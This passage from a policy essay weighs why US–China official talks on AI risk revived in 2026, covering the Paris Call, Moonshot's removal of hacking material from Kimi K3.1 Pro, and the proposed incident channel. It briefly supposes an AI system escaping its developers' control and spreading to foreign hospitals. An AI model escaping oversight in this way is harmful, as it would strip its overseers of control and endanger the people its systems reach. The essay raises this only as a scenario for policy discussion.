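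The dialogue round due in November is harder to trace. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's reported remarks to CNBC mentions a separate meeting of officials on AI, and by 5 December neither government appears to have announced one. The round may have taken place quietly among the delegations. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarizes Bessent's speech as describing a "new Shenzhen dialogue", and he did say that the leaders' meeting would advance the talks. The round may instead have been delayed. A delay of a few weeks would be normal in diplomacy, but it would also have seemed normal in the summer of 2024, after the Geneva meeting, and the next exchange came more than two years later.

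### The Paris Call and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The two governments' conduct outside the talks gives some further evidence. Neither China nor the United States signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised to have outsiders test AI "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported that month.

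The American absence from the Paris Call is easy to explain, because Trump and Kratsios had spent the autumn rejecting anything that resembled global governance. China's absence is a bit more surprising, because it had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and can't object to incident alerts as such, having just agreed to exchange them with Washington. Beijing may prefer a text from the UN. Its refusal is weak evidence that it doesn't take its duties seriously, since only six countries signed and a responsible government could still think the Call too weak to be worth signing.

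However, the US–China channel is more limited than the shared alerts the Call promises. If an escaped Chinese or American system reached Brazilian hospitals, nothing Washington and Beijing have announced would require either of them to tell Brazil. A channel that serves only the two countries is a sensible way to prevent war between them, but it doesn't fully carry out a duty owed to everyone.

The most encouraging act of restraint in these months came from a Chinese AI company, Moonshot. To limit misuse, it removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. According to The Next Web, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made, and the new model is still far better at hacking than the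 old one. On 4 November Moonshot also published the model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can try to train the missing skills back in.

Moonshot's decision would be evidence about China's duty, and not only Moonshot's, if the government had ordered it or had a rule that other companies must also follow. A company that wants foreign customers also has commercial reasons to look careful. Anyone who assumes that a Chinese company wouldn't do this without Beijing's approval would also have to assume that Beijing approved leaving in the hacking skills.

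The same standard applies to the United States. In the interview that Geopolitechs reproduced, Bessent said in May that everything the leading American laboratories had done with the government on safety had been "voluntary by the companies". If voluntary acts by companies don't count, neither government can point to much that it has done.

Moonshot's decision also shows that a leading Chinese laboratory can hold back a dangerous ability, measure the loss and still release a competitive model. A government considering whether to require this of every company would now find it harder to object that the loss would be too great.

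### Why the talks revived

The responsibility argument is one of at least four explanations for the return of official talks in 2026. Three others are fear of AI hacking, bargaining over trade, and the two leaders' own politics. These four explanations lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Duty | Talks that don't depend on good relations, some provision for other countries, and steps that neither side delays until the other acts |
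| Shared fear | A revival soon after a jump in hacking ability, an agenda of misuse and accidents, and some hurry |
| Trade bargaining | Trade officials in charge, promises on AI exchanged for chips or purchases, and talks that stall when trade talks do |
| Leaders' politics | Announcements around summits with little in between, vague terms, and different stories for the two publics |

Fear best explains the timing of the talks. The United States and China were already the two leading AI states in 2025, with whatever duties follow from that, but they held no formal talks on AI risk that year. In 2026, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model could pose a worldwide cyber risk. Shortly before Trump left for Beijing, American officials told reporters that they would explore a regular channel with China on AI, according to The Star. Bessent called Mythos a "step function jump" in the power of AI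 models. On the Chinese side, Xiao thought it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official dialogue, given the growing number of incidents with frontier systems.

Geopolitechs also described the Trump administration as "relatively lukewarm" about a dialogue on AI safety before then. So the main question is why the administration changed its mind, and Chinese ideas about the responsibility of major countries are unlikely to be the reason.

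Someone who believes in the duty can reasonably reply that it becomes more pressing as the danger grows. If so, duty also predicts that the talks would revive after Mythos, and the timing can't show whether duty or fear revived them. We have to look instead at what the two governments agreed to do, which mostly favors fear as the explanation. Attacks by criminals and misread accidents could hurt China and the United States themselves, so they'd want to discuss these risks even if they cared about nobody else.

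Fear doesn't describe Trump well, though, since earlier in September he had called worries about AI a hoax. Frightened governments would probably also have moved faster than these two, which took four months to get from agreeing on a dialogue to discussing AI at the end of a trade meeting. The two governments don't share all of their fears, either. In his November interview, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, as AsiaOne reported. The administration seems to fear both criminals and accidents, which is a reason to talk to China, and Chinese models, which is a reason to race it.

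Trade bargaining explains who took part in the talks. Fudan University's analysis of the May summit cites a Reuters report that trade negotiators had taken over most of the coordination on AI, and predicted that the talks would lean towards export controls as a result. But the analysis also gives a more practical reason for the arrangement, which is that the trade teams meet often and have a working channel. If AI safety had been used as leverage, we would expect one side to have gained something from it. Shen Dingli, a Shanghai scholar, told NPR that China wanted semiconductors from the May summit, but a stricter chip rule followed in November. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a license.

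Some Chinese commentators think Washington asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai in July (Asia Times, 2026). The dates don't fit very well, since Trump and Xi had agreed on the dialogue two months earlier.

The leaders' politics best explain the timing of the talks. The New York exchange came four days before the White House meeting, the channel came out of the visit, and the two governments set the next round for the month of the Shenzhen summit. The leaders' politics also fit the vagueness of the talks and the agreement on the name "super intelligence", which presumably pleased Trump. Gabriel Wildau, an analyst at the advisory firm Teneo, told NPR that Trump likes to appear as a master negotiator and that Xi wants to present China as an equal partner. A dialogue between "two leading AI powers"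 serves Xi's aim, but it does less for Trump, who left AI off his own list of achievements in May.

Fear among American officials probably started the talks, and their pace has since depended on the leaders' schedules. A sense of responsibility therefore explains very little about Washington's part in them. It might explain why Beijing agreed so readily, but so might the pleasure of being one of only two powers in the talks. Nothing in the record shows that Chinese leaders are insincere about responsibility, but they have not yet had to do anything in these talks that only a sense of responsibility would explain.

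### What to look for next

Use of the incident channel will be the strongest evidence of responsibility when it embarrasses the sender, since either government can already complain about the other's hackers without a new channel. If Beijing warned Washington about an escaped Chinese system before the Americans had worked out where it came from, it would be admitting a failure that it might have hidden. If it also warned the other countries affected, that would look much more like duty. The public might not hear about such a call for years, so the earlier signs will be more modest: named offices at both ends, a written list of what to report, and a joint drill to check that somebody answers.

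Moonshot has set a useful baseline for restraint that involves a sacrifice. The Chinese government could require every laboratory to remove cyberattack material from training, or forbid the release of weights for models that score above a set level on hacking tests. Chinese companies would lose users abroad under either rule, because free models are a large part of their appeal there. The American equivalent would be to replace voluntary cooperation with a mandatory safety test before release. Trump's wish to leave AI where it is makes that unlikely soon, so it is worth watching whether China would go first.

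The chip rule has already tested whether the talks can survive a crisis, but the result depends on whether the November round took place. If officials met, the dialogue continued within days of a serious dispute. If Beijing quietly postponed the meeting because of the rule, it repeated what it did publicly in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks over Taiwan. Either government could clear this up by publishing a date. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and an announcement there that the channel is working would also help.

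Taiwan would be a harder test than chips, but that test may not come for a while. After the May summit, Trump called arms sales to the island a "very good negotiating chip", according to Michigan Public, and he may prefer to withhold approval to keep that leverage. If he does approve a large sale, the test will be whether the next AI meeting still takes place as scheduled.
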